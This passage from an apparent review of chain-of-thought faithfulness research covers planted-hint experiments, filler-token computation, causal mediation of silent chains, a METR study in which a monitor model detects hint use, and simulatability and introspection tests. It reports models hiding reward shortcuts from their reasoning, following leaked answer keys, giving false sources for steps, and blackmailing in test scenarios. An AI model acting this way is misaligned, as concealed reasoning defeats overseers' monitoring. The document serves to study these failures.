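Inserting a mistake produces text that the model would probably not have written. If the answer then changes, the model may be responding to the unusual text, and if it doesn't, the model may have detected the mistake and ignored it. Cutting a chain short can be just as unnatural. *Broken Chains* (2026) reports that a Gemini model solved 67% of competition mathematics problems with no reasoning and 17% with truncated reasoning. Since a cut can make the model less accurate than it is with no reasoning, a changed answer does not prove that the missing steps were useful.

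A less intrusive method uses only text that the model produces. *Thought Anchors* describes letting a model continue 100 times from the same point and comparing the continuations that contain a particular sentence with those in which the model wrote something different in its place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the final answer is 12 in 80% of the continuations with the sentence and 30% of those without it. Chance determined which sentence the model wrote, so the comparison works like a randomized experiment and the sentence probably caused the difference.

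In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of resampling with artificial edits in decision-making tasks and found that the edits had small and unstable effects. They also used resampling to check the reasons models gave for their actions. In test scenarios where a model could resort to blackmail, sentences about preserving itself, which a reader would naturally take as the motive, had little effect on whether it blackmailed anyone.

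Long chains also contain repetition. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), altering or deleting a single step hardly ever had a meaningful effect, probably because the model could recover the same information from other steps. A step that can be deleted without effect may therefore still be useful. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) reports that only a small subset of steps affects the answer and calls many of the rest decorative, but acknowledges that its measure is approximate and may miss some of the ways a step matters.

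Another problem is that chains usually state their answer near the end. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) hypothesizes that a model given a finished chain mostly copies the stated answer and makes little use of the steps before it. If so, corrupting a calculation but leaving "the answer is 18" in place would have little effect, even if the model had originally needed the calculation to get 18. Lanham and colleagues partly avoided this problem by letting the model write the rest of the chain after the mistake. Their cutting test didn't address it, so some of the jump at the end of a curve may come from the sentence that states the answer.

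### Dots that do the work of words

A model can also depend on its text without using the text's meaning. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) demonstrated this with a small four-layer transformer of 34 million parameters. The model received a list of short strings of digits and had to determine whether any three add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

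With 12 items in the list, a model that had to answer immediately was right 66% of the time, close to guessing, while a model that first produced a row of dots was right every time. A reader can learn nothing from the dots, but the answer depends on them because each one gives the network another position at which to compute. One layer can add up a different pair of items at each dot, and the next can look for a third item that completes the sum.

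The model can compute at all the dots in parallel, but it cannot write down a result at one dot and build on it at a later one, so the dots do not extend a transformer beyond TC⁰ as a real chain of thought can. Learning to use the dots was also hard, and required training examples in which written steps broke the problem into independent parts. When Pfau and colleagues trained the model on dots alone, it reached only about 71%. When the written examples followed a more natural order, with later steps depending on earlier ones, it generally failed to use the dots.

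Lanham and colleagues found no benefit from dots in 2023, but some newer models do benefit without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), dots raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open model, from 61% to 70% on questions that require finding a fact and then a letter in it. On another task, adding two numerical facts, 50 counting tokens raised the accuracy of Kimi K2 from 27.3% to 35.6%. The filler helped only when it came after the question, which makes sense if the model uses those positions to work on the question. These gains are modest, but they mean the dots test now has to be repeated for each model.

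Ordinary sentences also give a model extra positions in which to compute. If the model gets an answer wrong after someone deletes its reasoning, it may have lost the information in the sentences or only the extra positions. Replacing the reasoning with dots that fill the same number of positions helps to distinguish these two causes, although a row of dots may be unfamiliar to the model.

### Unused reasoning can be true

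A chain of thought that has no effect on the answer may still describe correctly how the model reached it. Suppose a model multiplies 0.3 by 0.24 within its layers, arrives at 7.2% before writing anything, and then writes out the same multiplication. Cutting or corrupting the text would not change the answer, but the text would still describe the calculation accurately. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the fact can be faithful. They argue only that it has more ways of being unfaithful, since nothing forces it to match what the model did.

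Conversely, a model can pass the tests in this section while its written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favors option C, and the model argues for C without mentioning the professor. Corrupting the argument might well change the answer, so the model would pass, but a reader would still not know why it argued for C. Tests that check whether the reasoning mentions the professor can therefore disagree with tests that alter the text. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found such disagreements in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, where they applied both kinds of test to the same chains of thought.

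## Experiments that plant a cause and check whether the explanation names it

To show that an explanation leaves out a cause, an experimenter has to know what the cause was, and the surest way to know is to plant it. Psychologists did this with people long before anyone tried it on language models. Researchers disagreed about what the psychologists' results meant, and the same disagreement has since arisen about chains of thought.

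### Choosing between identical stockings

In a study from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), interviewers posing as market researchers showed passersby four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked which was the best quality. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, reports that 12% of the 52 participants chose the leftmost pair, 17% the next, 31% the third and 40% the rightmost. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned the pair's position. When they asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

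If position had not mattered, each pair would have attracted about 13 people. The rightmost pair attracted about 21, so position probably swayed some of them, but others would have picked that pair anyway. The experiment shows that position influenced the group, but not which individuals it influenced.

In another of the studies, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorizing the pairs doubled the share of expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all of the pairs but almost never cited them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

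Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by observing what did. They tested this on students who read an extract from a novel, either with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who read it said it had increased that impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. Because both groups gave similar wrong answers, the answers probably came from a shared theory about what moves readers. People relying on that theory will also be right whenever the real cause is obvious, so a correct explanation does not prove that they observed the cause.

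The studies have weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they found the stocking effect by accident while trying to test the effect of scent. Later attempts to replicate the stocking effect had mixed results. Nakajima and colleagues mention a version with socks in which the effect appeared only when shoppers were in a hurry. They also describe an experiment in which people using their right hand took 62% of items from the rightmost row, and people using their left hand took 63% from the leftmost.

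*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a philosophical objection to the stocking study. It argues that the study tested whether people knew the causes of their decision process, and that critics of introspection have confused this with knowing the process itself. A shopper might truthfully report feeling each pair, finding little difference and settling on the last one, without knowing that its position had influenced the choice. On this view, the study shows that people can be unaware of an influence, but not that they misdescribe the steps they went through.

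### Hints in the prompt

The same design works better on a language model in one respect, because an experimenter can give the model the same question with and without the cue, whereas a shopper can see the stockings for the first time only once.

Miles Turpin and colleagues applied the design to chains of thought from GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. In another, the prompt suggested an answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that the models often picked the option the pattern favored and never mentioned the reordering. When the pattern favored a wrong answer, the models wrote detailed arguments for it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%.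 Turpin and colleagues also used questions involving social stereotypes and found that the models defended stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype.

Those models are now several generations old, and neither was a reasoning model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They used six kinds of hint:

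- a professor's opinion;
- a claim that the model had chosen the option before;
- a visual pattern marking the option;
- metadata containing an answer;
- grading code that revealed the expected answer;
- a message that gave the answer and said the model had gained unauthorized access to it.

A hint test of this kind has four steps:

1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. The model answers the same question with a hint that points to another option.
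3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, the researchers count the hint as used.
4. They check whether the chain of thought from the second run acknowledges the hint.

The mention rate is the share of used hints that the chain acknowledges. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a later study that used the same six categories, reports that it was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models mentioned hints less often on graduate-level science questions than on easier exam questions. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the models were not omitting hints simply to keep their explanations short.

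Chen and colleagues then tested whether more training would help. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, and rewarded only the final answer. The rate at which chains mentioned the hints rose modestly and then levelled off. In other training runs, where following a hint was a shortcut to the reward, the models learned to take the shortcut, but their chains generally mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Rewarding the final answer does not encourage a model to mention the shortcut. This result is more worrying for anyone who reads chains to catch cheating, because the training had made the hint a regular part of how the models got their answers.

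### Twelve open models and two ways of counting

Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. They ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six hints, which all pointed to the same wrong option. Depending on the model, the hints caused 20% to 45% of answers to switch to the hinted option.

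Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. For a second count, a program searched the chains for telltale words such as "professor", and three other language models judged the chains that had none. The table leaves out the visual hint, which rarely worked.

| Hint | Answers changed | Claude's count | Word-search count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
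| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key from unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two counts differ most for the professor's opinion. A chain might contain the professor's view and a promise to check it independently, followed by an argument for the professor's answer. The word search would count this as a mention, but Claude might classify the argument as not relying on the professor. The higher figure is useful for finding how often the professor came up at all, and the lower one for how often the model admitted following the professor.

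By Claude's count, the models' scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters but scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Young attributes the differences mainly to training methods, which is plausible, but a comparison of 12 models that differ in many other ways can't establish it.

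DeepSeek R1's mention rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests three possible reasons for the difference: more explicit hints, a change in the online version of the model, and a judge that accepted more kinds of acknowledgment. One of the new hints, the stolen answer key, included an explicit instruction to use the information. A published mention rate therefore describes a model with a particular set of hints and a particular judge.

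It is also unclear which kinds of hint models tend to hide. Young found that models admitted to breaking rules more readily than to giving in to social pressure, and suggests that safety training may have taught them to discuss ethical violations openly. But *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found that models mentioned flattering hints more often than leaked answers. When Young counted mentions by word search, the professor's opinion was also the hint mentioned most often, so part of the disagreement may come from how researchers detect a mention. The content of a hint matters too. In *Unspoken Hints*, models acknowledged correct equations in more than 80% of cases on two sets of mathematics problems, perhaps because an equation, unlike an answer letter, gives them something to work with.

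A reasoning model usually writes its chain of thought separately from the answer it gives the user. Young also compared how often the two mention the hint, using a rougher count based only on keywords. About 87.5% of the chains mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains and none of its answers. Young calls this suppression, but the gap may partly reflect ordinary summarizing, since a short final answer leaves out most of what is in the chain.

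### Asking the model afterwards

In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. After each answer, he also asked the model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning.

With ordinary instructions to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. Among the models with a full set of trials, the rate ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Mehta asked afterwards, they confirmed noticing it 99.4% of the time. Telling models in advance that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

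These rates aren't comparable with those of Chen and colleagues or Young, because Mehta divided by all trials instead of only those in which the model followed the hint. A trial in which the model ignores the hint, solves the problem and writes down its solution counts as silent in Mehta's figures, even though the explanation may be complete.

Mehta interprets the follow-up as evidence that the models had noticed the hints and chosen not to report them. A simpler possibility is that the models found the hints when asked, since the follow-up came in the same conversation and the question and its hint were still in the input. A model could do this whether or not the hint had affected its earlier answer. Nisbett and Wilson met a similar problem. When they asked students directly about the word pairs, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected them, but for some words, far more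 students reported an influence than the pairs could have affected.

Mehta also told models, before they answered, to look for hints and report any they saw. The models then mentioned the hint in every trial of the main experiment, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models follow misleading hints more often. The 68.2% figure may be an overestimate, because Mehta detected mentions by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice". If he used the same search on the trials without hints, "I see no hints here" would have counted as a false report. Even so, an instruction that makes a model mention every hint is of little use if it also makes the model mention hints that aren't there.

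### From planted hints to ordinary explanations

Suppose a researcher plants hints in 1,000 questions. The model changes its answer to the hinted option 200 times, and its chain of thought mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, a mention rate of 25%. In the other 150 cases, the researcher has good evidence that the hint influenced the answer and that the explanation left it out. The main strength of the design is that it provides this evidence without anyone having to look inside the model or guess at its true reasoning.

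Some of the 150 cases may be due to chance. If the model changes 6% of its answers whenever it repeats a test, and the changes are spread evenly over the three other options, about 20 of the 1,000 answers will switch to the hinted option by chance. An explanation that leaves out the hint would be correct in those cases. Removing 20 cases from 200 changes a rate of 25% only slightly, but if a weak hint appeared to change only 40 answers, chance would account for half of them.

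The 75% omission rate covers only the 200 questions on which the hint had an effect, not the other 800, and it ignores everything else that influenced those 200 answers. It can't be applied to the model's everyday explanations, because hints of this kind are rare in ordinary prompts and nobody knows how often something comparable, such as the order of a list or a user's apparent opinion, decides an answer. The test can prove that a particular explanation is incomplete but not that it is complete, since a chain that mentions the professor may still leave out another factor that the researcher didn't think to plant.

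### Whether a chain of thought is an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue from this evidence that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, so nobody should call a system interpretable just because it writes out its reasoning. In their sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

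They set three conditions for a faithful chain. Its steps must be sound by the standards of the subject. They must be causally relevant, meaning that replacing a step with its opposite would change the conclusion. They must also be complete, disclosing all the relevant causes. Suppose a model correctly works out the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and someone then adds the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. If the model copies 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, a reader sees an ordinary addition error and looks for the fault in the wrong place.

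Barez and colleagues require soundness, which goes further than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation match the process. If a model reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately, Barez and colleagues would call the report unfaithful, although an engineer trying to fix the model would find it very useful. They are more flexible about completeness, and accept that a chain of thought can omit much of the internal computation and still give enough insight for a particular task. They also want people to keep using chains of thought to communicate and solve problems, but to check them by other means before relying on them as explanations.

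The main dispute is over how much a chain of thought can omit and still be faithful. Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A transformer computes many things in parallel, so an account written one step at a time has to leave most of them out. The hint might be omitted for this reason, and the rest of the chain could still be accurate. This resembles the philosophical objection to the stocking study, that failing to name an influence is different from misdescribing the steps.

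They repeated the hint test on three small models, using a professor's opinion, metadata, or black squares next to the favored option as the hint. At least 80% of the chains of thought that followed a hint did not mention it, and with metadata and black squares almost none did. They then ran two other tests on the chains that left out the hint. Replacing the chain with dots changed the answer in roughly 20% to 40% of cases for one model with the professor's hint, but usually in under 20% for the other two. Erasing the chain's steps from the model's weights gave higher figures. At least half of the testable chains from the same model contained a step that mattered.

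These results show that many chains that don't mention the hint still affect the model's answer. They don't establish whether those chains explain why the model argued for the hinted answer, and the figures vary too much between models and tests to support a general percentage of faithful chains.

### Trying sixteen times

To separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness, Zaman and Srivastava introduced a measure called faithful@k, the chance of getting at least one explanation that mentions the hint in k attempts. They generated 128 responses to each question. If n of them followed the hint and c of those n mentioned it, then

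faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen explanations are silent. They reasoned that the score should rise with k if models leave the hint out because their explanations are incomplete, and stay flat if the explanations are truly unfaithful.

With the professor's hint, the score for Gemma, a small Google model, rose to about 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. With metadata and black squares, more attempts made little difference for any model.

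A high score at 16 attempts is easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose 40 responses follow the hint and four of them mention it:

| Attempts (k) | faithful@k |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 8 | 61% |
| 16 | 88% |

The model is the same in every row. The score rises from one row to the next on any question where the model mentions the hint sometimes but not always, and it stays at zero where the model never does. The rise therefore shows that Gemma can report the professor's hint and that whether it does so in a given response is partly chance. For someone who reads only one explanation, the odds are those in the first row.

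Zaman and Srivastava also take the rise as a sign that tight length limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because having the model write 16 explanations doesn't let any of them be longer. Other evidence on length is mixed. Zaman and Srivastava cite a finding that models trained to reason at length mention hints more often, but Chen and colleagues found that chains of thought that didn't mention the hint were longer than those that did, and Young found no consistent relationship across 12 models.

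### How an unmentioned hint can act through the text

A hint could push the model straight to an answer, whatever the chain contains, or it could change the chain, which then leads to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava separated these effects with causal mediation analysis, which involves combining prompts and chains from different runs. The probabilities below are from an invented example in which the hint favors option C.

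| Prompt | Chain of thought | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| Hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| No hint | Written with the hint, but silent about it | 45% |

Adding the hint while keeping the old chain raises the probability by 20 percentage points, which is the direct effect. Removing the hint but inserting the chain it produced raises the probability by 35 points, which is the indirect effect.

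In the real data for the professor's hint, the indirect effect was significant for every model and question set, even though these chains never mentioned the professor. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, which states the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. The chains that didn't mention the hint also had their effect partly by making the other options less likely.

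*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests how this could happen. A model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which option to examine first or which doubt to pursue, and hidden information can bias each choice while every step still looks reasonable. Zaman and Srivastava found some signs of this inside the models. They translated the models' intermediate activations into words and looked at places in silent chains where words such as "professor" ranked among the top five. These places were often near "however" or at the start of a numbered step, where an argument can change direction.

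A chain of thought can influence the answer even if it doesn't mention the hint. But a persuasive argument for C would raise the probability of C even if the professor's opinion had already led the model to C and the model wrote the argument to fit. An indirect effect through the chain is therefore compatible with rationalization and doesn't make the text a good guide to why the model favored C.

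The version of the paper that appeared at a major conference in July 2026 extends the comparison to reasoning models. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim there that all chains are faithful, only that the absence of hint words does not by itself prove a chain unfaithful. Barez and colleagues could accept this, since they too allow that an incomplete chain can be useful. The two groups still disagree about how serious the omission is. A chain that leaves out a colleague's note in the patient's file may be good enough for a doctor who wants to check the logic of a diagnosis, but not for one who wants to know whether the model would have reached the same diagnosis without the note.

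### Hints that take work to use

The hints in these experiments are easy to use. A model can read "the answer is C" and write C without intermediate steps, so it doesn't need to put the hint in its chain. In August 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. One was a programmer's note that gave the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To use it, a model has to count the phrase's 54 characters and add 4,002 to get 4,056.

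METR used mathematics problems with whole-number answers instead of multiple-choice options, and chose ones that the model had failed in all 10 attempts, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. If the model solved such a problem after seeing a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint. METR wrote 131 hints and estimated how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B could work out each one without writing out any reasoning. The three hints taken from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model.

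The researchers applied two standards to the chains. Under the strict one, the chain has to acknowledge the hint, and the models often failed this even with complex hints. Under the relaxed one, the chain only has to show every major step of working out the hint. For example, if the hint is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a chain might attribute the idea of multiplying 8 by 2 to a dream, then add 7 and answer 23. This chain passes the relaxed standard because it shows the calculation, but fails the strict one because it gives a false source for it. A chain that attributes 23 to divine inspiration, with no calculation, fails both.

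METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use the hint. Only three plausibly failed the relaxed standard, and those may have been labelling errors. This fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction between necessary and optional written reasoning. It also suggests that low mention rates for simple hints are weak evidence of whether a model could hide a long, complicated plan.

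The relaxed standard would not satisfy someone who wants a true account of the model's reasons, since a false story about a dream can meet it. METR was more interested in whether a monitor could catch the behavior. It gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the chain but not the prompt, and asked whether the solver had solved the problem itself or used a hint. The monitor caught 99.3% of the runs that used a hint and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. It caught about 99% even with trivial hints, which were often missing from the chains, possibly because a right answer to a very hard problem without a proper derivation is suspicious enough.

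Those figures would be less impressive if cheating were rare. If 100 out of 10,000 chains used a hint, the monitor would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others. It would also lack an advantage it had in the experiment, where it only had to detect the use of an outside answer to a mathematics problem.

The experiment also depended on an unnatural prompt. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually tried to solve the problem and ignored the hints, many of them more than 85% of the time. METR therefore wrote instructions that made the models use hints reliably, and acknowledges that these may also have made the models mention hints more often than usual. To check, it tried prompts designed to make models hide their reasoning, and the results held up under modest pressure. But prompting is a weak way to teach a model to hide its reasoning, because developers do not train reasoning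 models to follow instructions about how to write their chains of thought. Training that rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning would be a harder test.

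## Tests of whether explanations predict what the model does

A hint test can catch a missing cause only if an experimenter has planted it. A broader test checks whether an explanation helps people anticipate what a system will do, which is one of the main reasons they want explanations. If a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and gives his age as the main reason, a reader should expect a different prediction for a much younger man with the same symptoms. If the model makes the same prediction for both, the explanation has misled the reader. Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs, and researchers can measure how much an explanation improves those predictions.

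This kind of test can catch incomplete explanations that other tests miss. In the two-test task, the explanation "test A was positive" passed a test that deletes inputs, but a reader who relies on it will wrongly expect a flag when both tests are positive.

### Measuring the gain

Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2023 and called it counterfactual simulatability. They measured how accurately an observer who had read a model's explanation could predict the model's answers to counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the original question.

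*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out two weaknesses in that approach. High accuracy may only mean that the answers were easy to guess, so the observer also needs to predict them without the explanation. The altered question can also depend on knowledge that the explanation doesn't cover. In one example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1 gram. The observer then has to predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, which depends on how much the model thinks a dollar bill weighs.

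Mayne and colleagues therefore compare accuracy with and without the explanation, and divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer predicts 70% of a model's answers correctly without its explanations and 80% with them. The gain is 10 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the normalized gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or one third. A score of 1 means the observer predicted every answer correctly with the explanations, and a negative score means the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

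The score reflects only the net change in errors. In this example, errors fall from 300 to 200 in 1,000 predictions. The explanations might have corrected 100 errors and caused none, or corrected 150 and caused 50.

### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests become less informative as newer models stop following hints, and they designed their measure to avoid this problem. They applied it to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 1,000 question pairs from each of seven datasets.

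Six of the datasets are tables of records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees who quit, income, and customers' responses to a bank's marketing. The researchers turned each record into a short description and asked the model a yes-or-no question about it. The second question in a pair described another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two attributes. Using existing records avoided impossible cases, such as a patient produced by an earlier method who was in her thirties but had gone through menopause at 40 or later.

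The questions in the seventh dataset, Moral Machines, are about which of two outcomes is preferable when a self-driving car can't avoid a fatal crash. The dataset's pairs keep the same kinds of people but change the number of each.

Five models, four of them also among the 18 tested, acted as observers. For each pair, they were given the first question, the tested model's answer, and the second question. They predicted the model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation of the first answer and once with it. The table gives their average results for eight of the tested models.

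| Tested model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

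Explanations helped for all 18 models, with normalized gains from 11% to 37%. In the Qwen family, the gain rose steadily with size, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Size made no consistent difference among the commercial models, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Letting a model reason longer before answering also made little difference.

The subject mattered more, with an average gain across the models of 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for Moral Machines. For Gemma 3 12B on Moral Machines, the gain was −30.4%, so the observers would have done better to ignore that model's explanations. Two models also scored only 9.4% and 2.9% on a separate set of questions about social stereotypes. The overall averages are therefore a poor guide to explanations of moral or socially sensitive choices.

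Part of the gain came from observers wrongly predicting a change less often. When the tested model gave the same answer to both questions, observers predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without the explanation, depending on the observer, and in 12% to 20% with it. But an explanation could have this effect by making the first answer look well supported, even if the reasons in it were not the model's own.

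### Explanations that misled every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers who read it wrongly predicted the model's second answer. For the ten models whose rates they list, this happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, most often with the smallest models. The definition doesn't require the observers to have been right without the explanation, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct an error rather than caused one.

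In one example, researchers asked GPT-5.2 what a car with failed brakes should do if continuing straight ahead would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the four men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question. In both cases, a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice after the swap.

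Outside Moral Machines, the models showed little sign of hiding their use of protected characteristics. In the income data, misleading explanations were about equally common whether or not the two records differed in race, sex or age, but more common when the records differed in education or occupation. In the breast cancer data, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the records differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly struggled to describe how they used relevant attributes.

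### Explanations written by another model

Any sensible explanation might help an observer predict the tested model's behavior, even if the system that wrote it had no information about how that model worked. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family. The other model had given the same answer to the same question, so only the explanation changed. They used the three strongest models from each family.

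| Family of tested model | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with outside explanations | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, the models' own explanations improved observers' predictions more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. But explanations from other models, which had seen only the question and the answer, still produced between 88% and 95% of the gain. If observers start at about 71% accuracy, a model's own explanations lead to between 5 and 12 more correct predictions in 1,000 than another model's explanations do.

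Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to privileged access, a model's ability to report facts about itself that an outside observer could not infer as well. Some of the difference could come from a model reading its own chain of thought, but the Gemma models also had an advantage, and they don't write a separate chain of thought.

One of their examples suggests a simpler explanation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon quit. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude stressed low salary, a junior position, age and education. A second record described someone with more education and more time at the company, and the two models disagreed about it. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

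GPT-5.2's explanation may have drawn on access to how it made its decision, in which time at the company mattered. Or GPT-5.2 may have learned in training that new employees tend to quit. It could then use that association both to make the prediction and to write a plausible explanation, without any access to how it had made the prediction. Claude learned somewhat different associations, so its explanation would fit GPT-5.2's behavior less well. Ruling out this second possibility would require explanations from a model nearly identical to GPT-5.2, but Mayne and colleagues used only models from other families.

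### Training a model to predict itself

The comparison with outside models follows an earlier experiment in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models about their own hypothetical answers. For example, a model might be asked what the second character of its output would be if someone asked it to complete a given sentence. The model had to reply immediately, without writing out the completion first.

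Before training on the task, models predicted their own behavior little better than guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on new kinds of prompt. They also trained other models to predict that model from the same number of examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More training examples did not close the gap.

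A second experiment changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On new prompts where its answers had changed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%. GPT-4o was therefore not just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model could internally work out that it would write "Fuji", then answer "u". That would explain why the models failed on questions about long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a model can't compose a whole story before producing its first word.

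A model that simulates itself would learn its answer but not necessarily the reasons for it. Binder and colleagues also tested whether models could predict when a hint or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" would sway them, which is closer to what a reader wants from an explanation. On one such task, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time, so Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

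### Comparing a model with its near-twin

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used a stricter comparison. A model's reports might match its own behavior better than they match another model's simply because the two models differ. The researchers therefore included pairs of nearly identical models, such as two versions of one model trained from different random starting points.

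They tested 21 open models, with no extra training, on sentences that differed in one grammatical detail. For each pair of sentences, they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences:

direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

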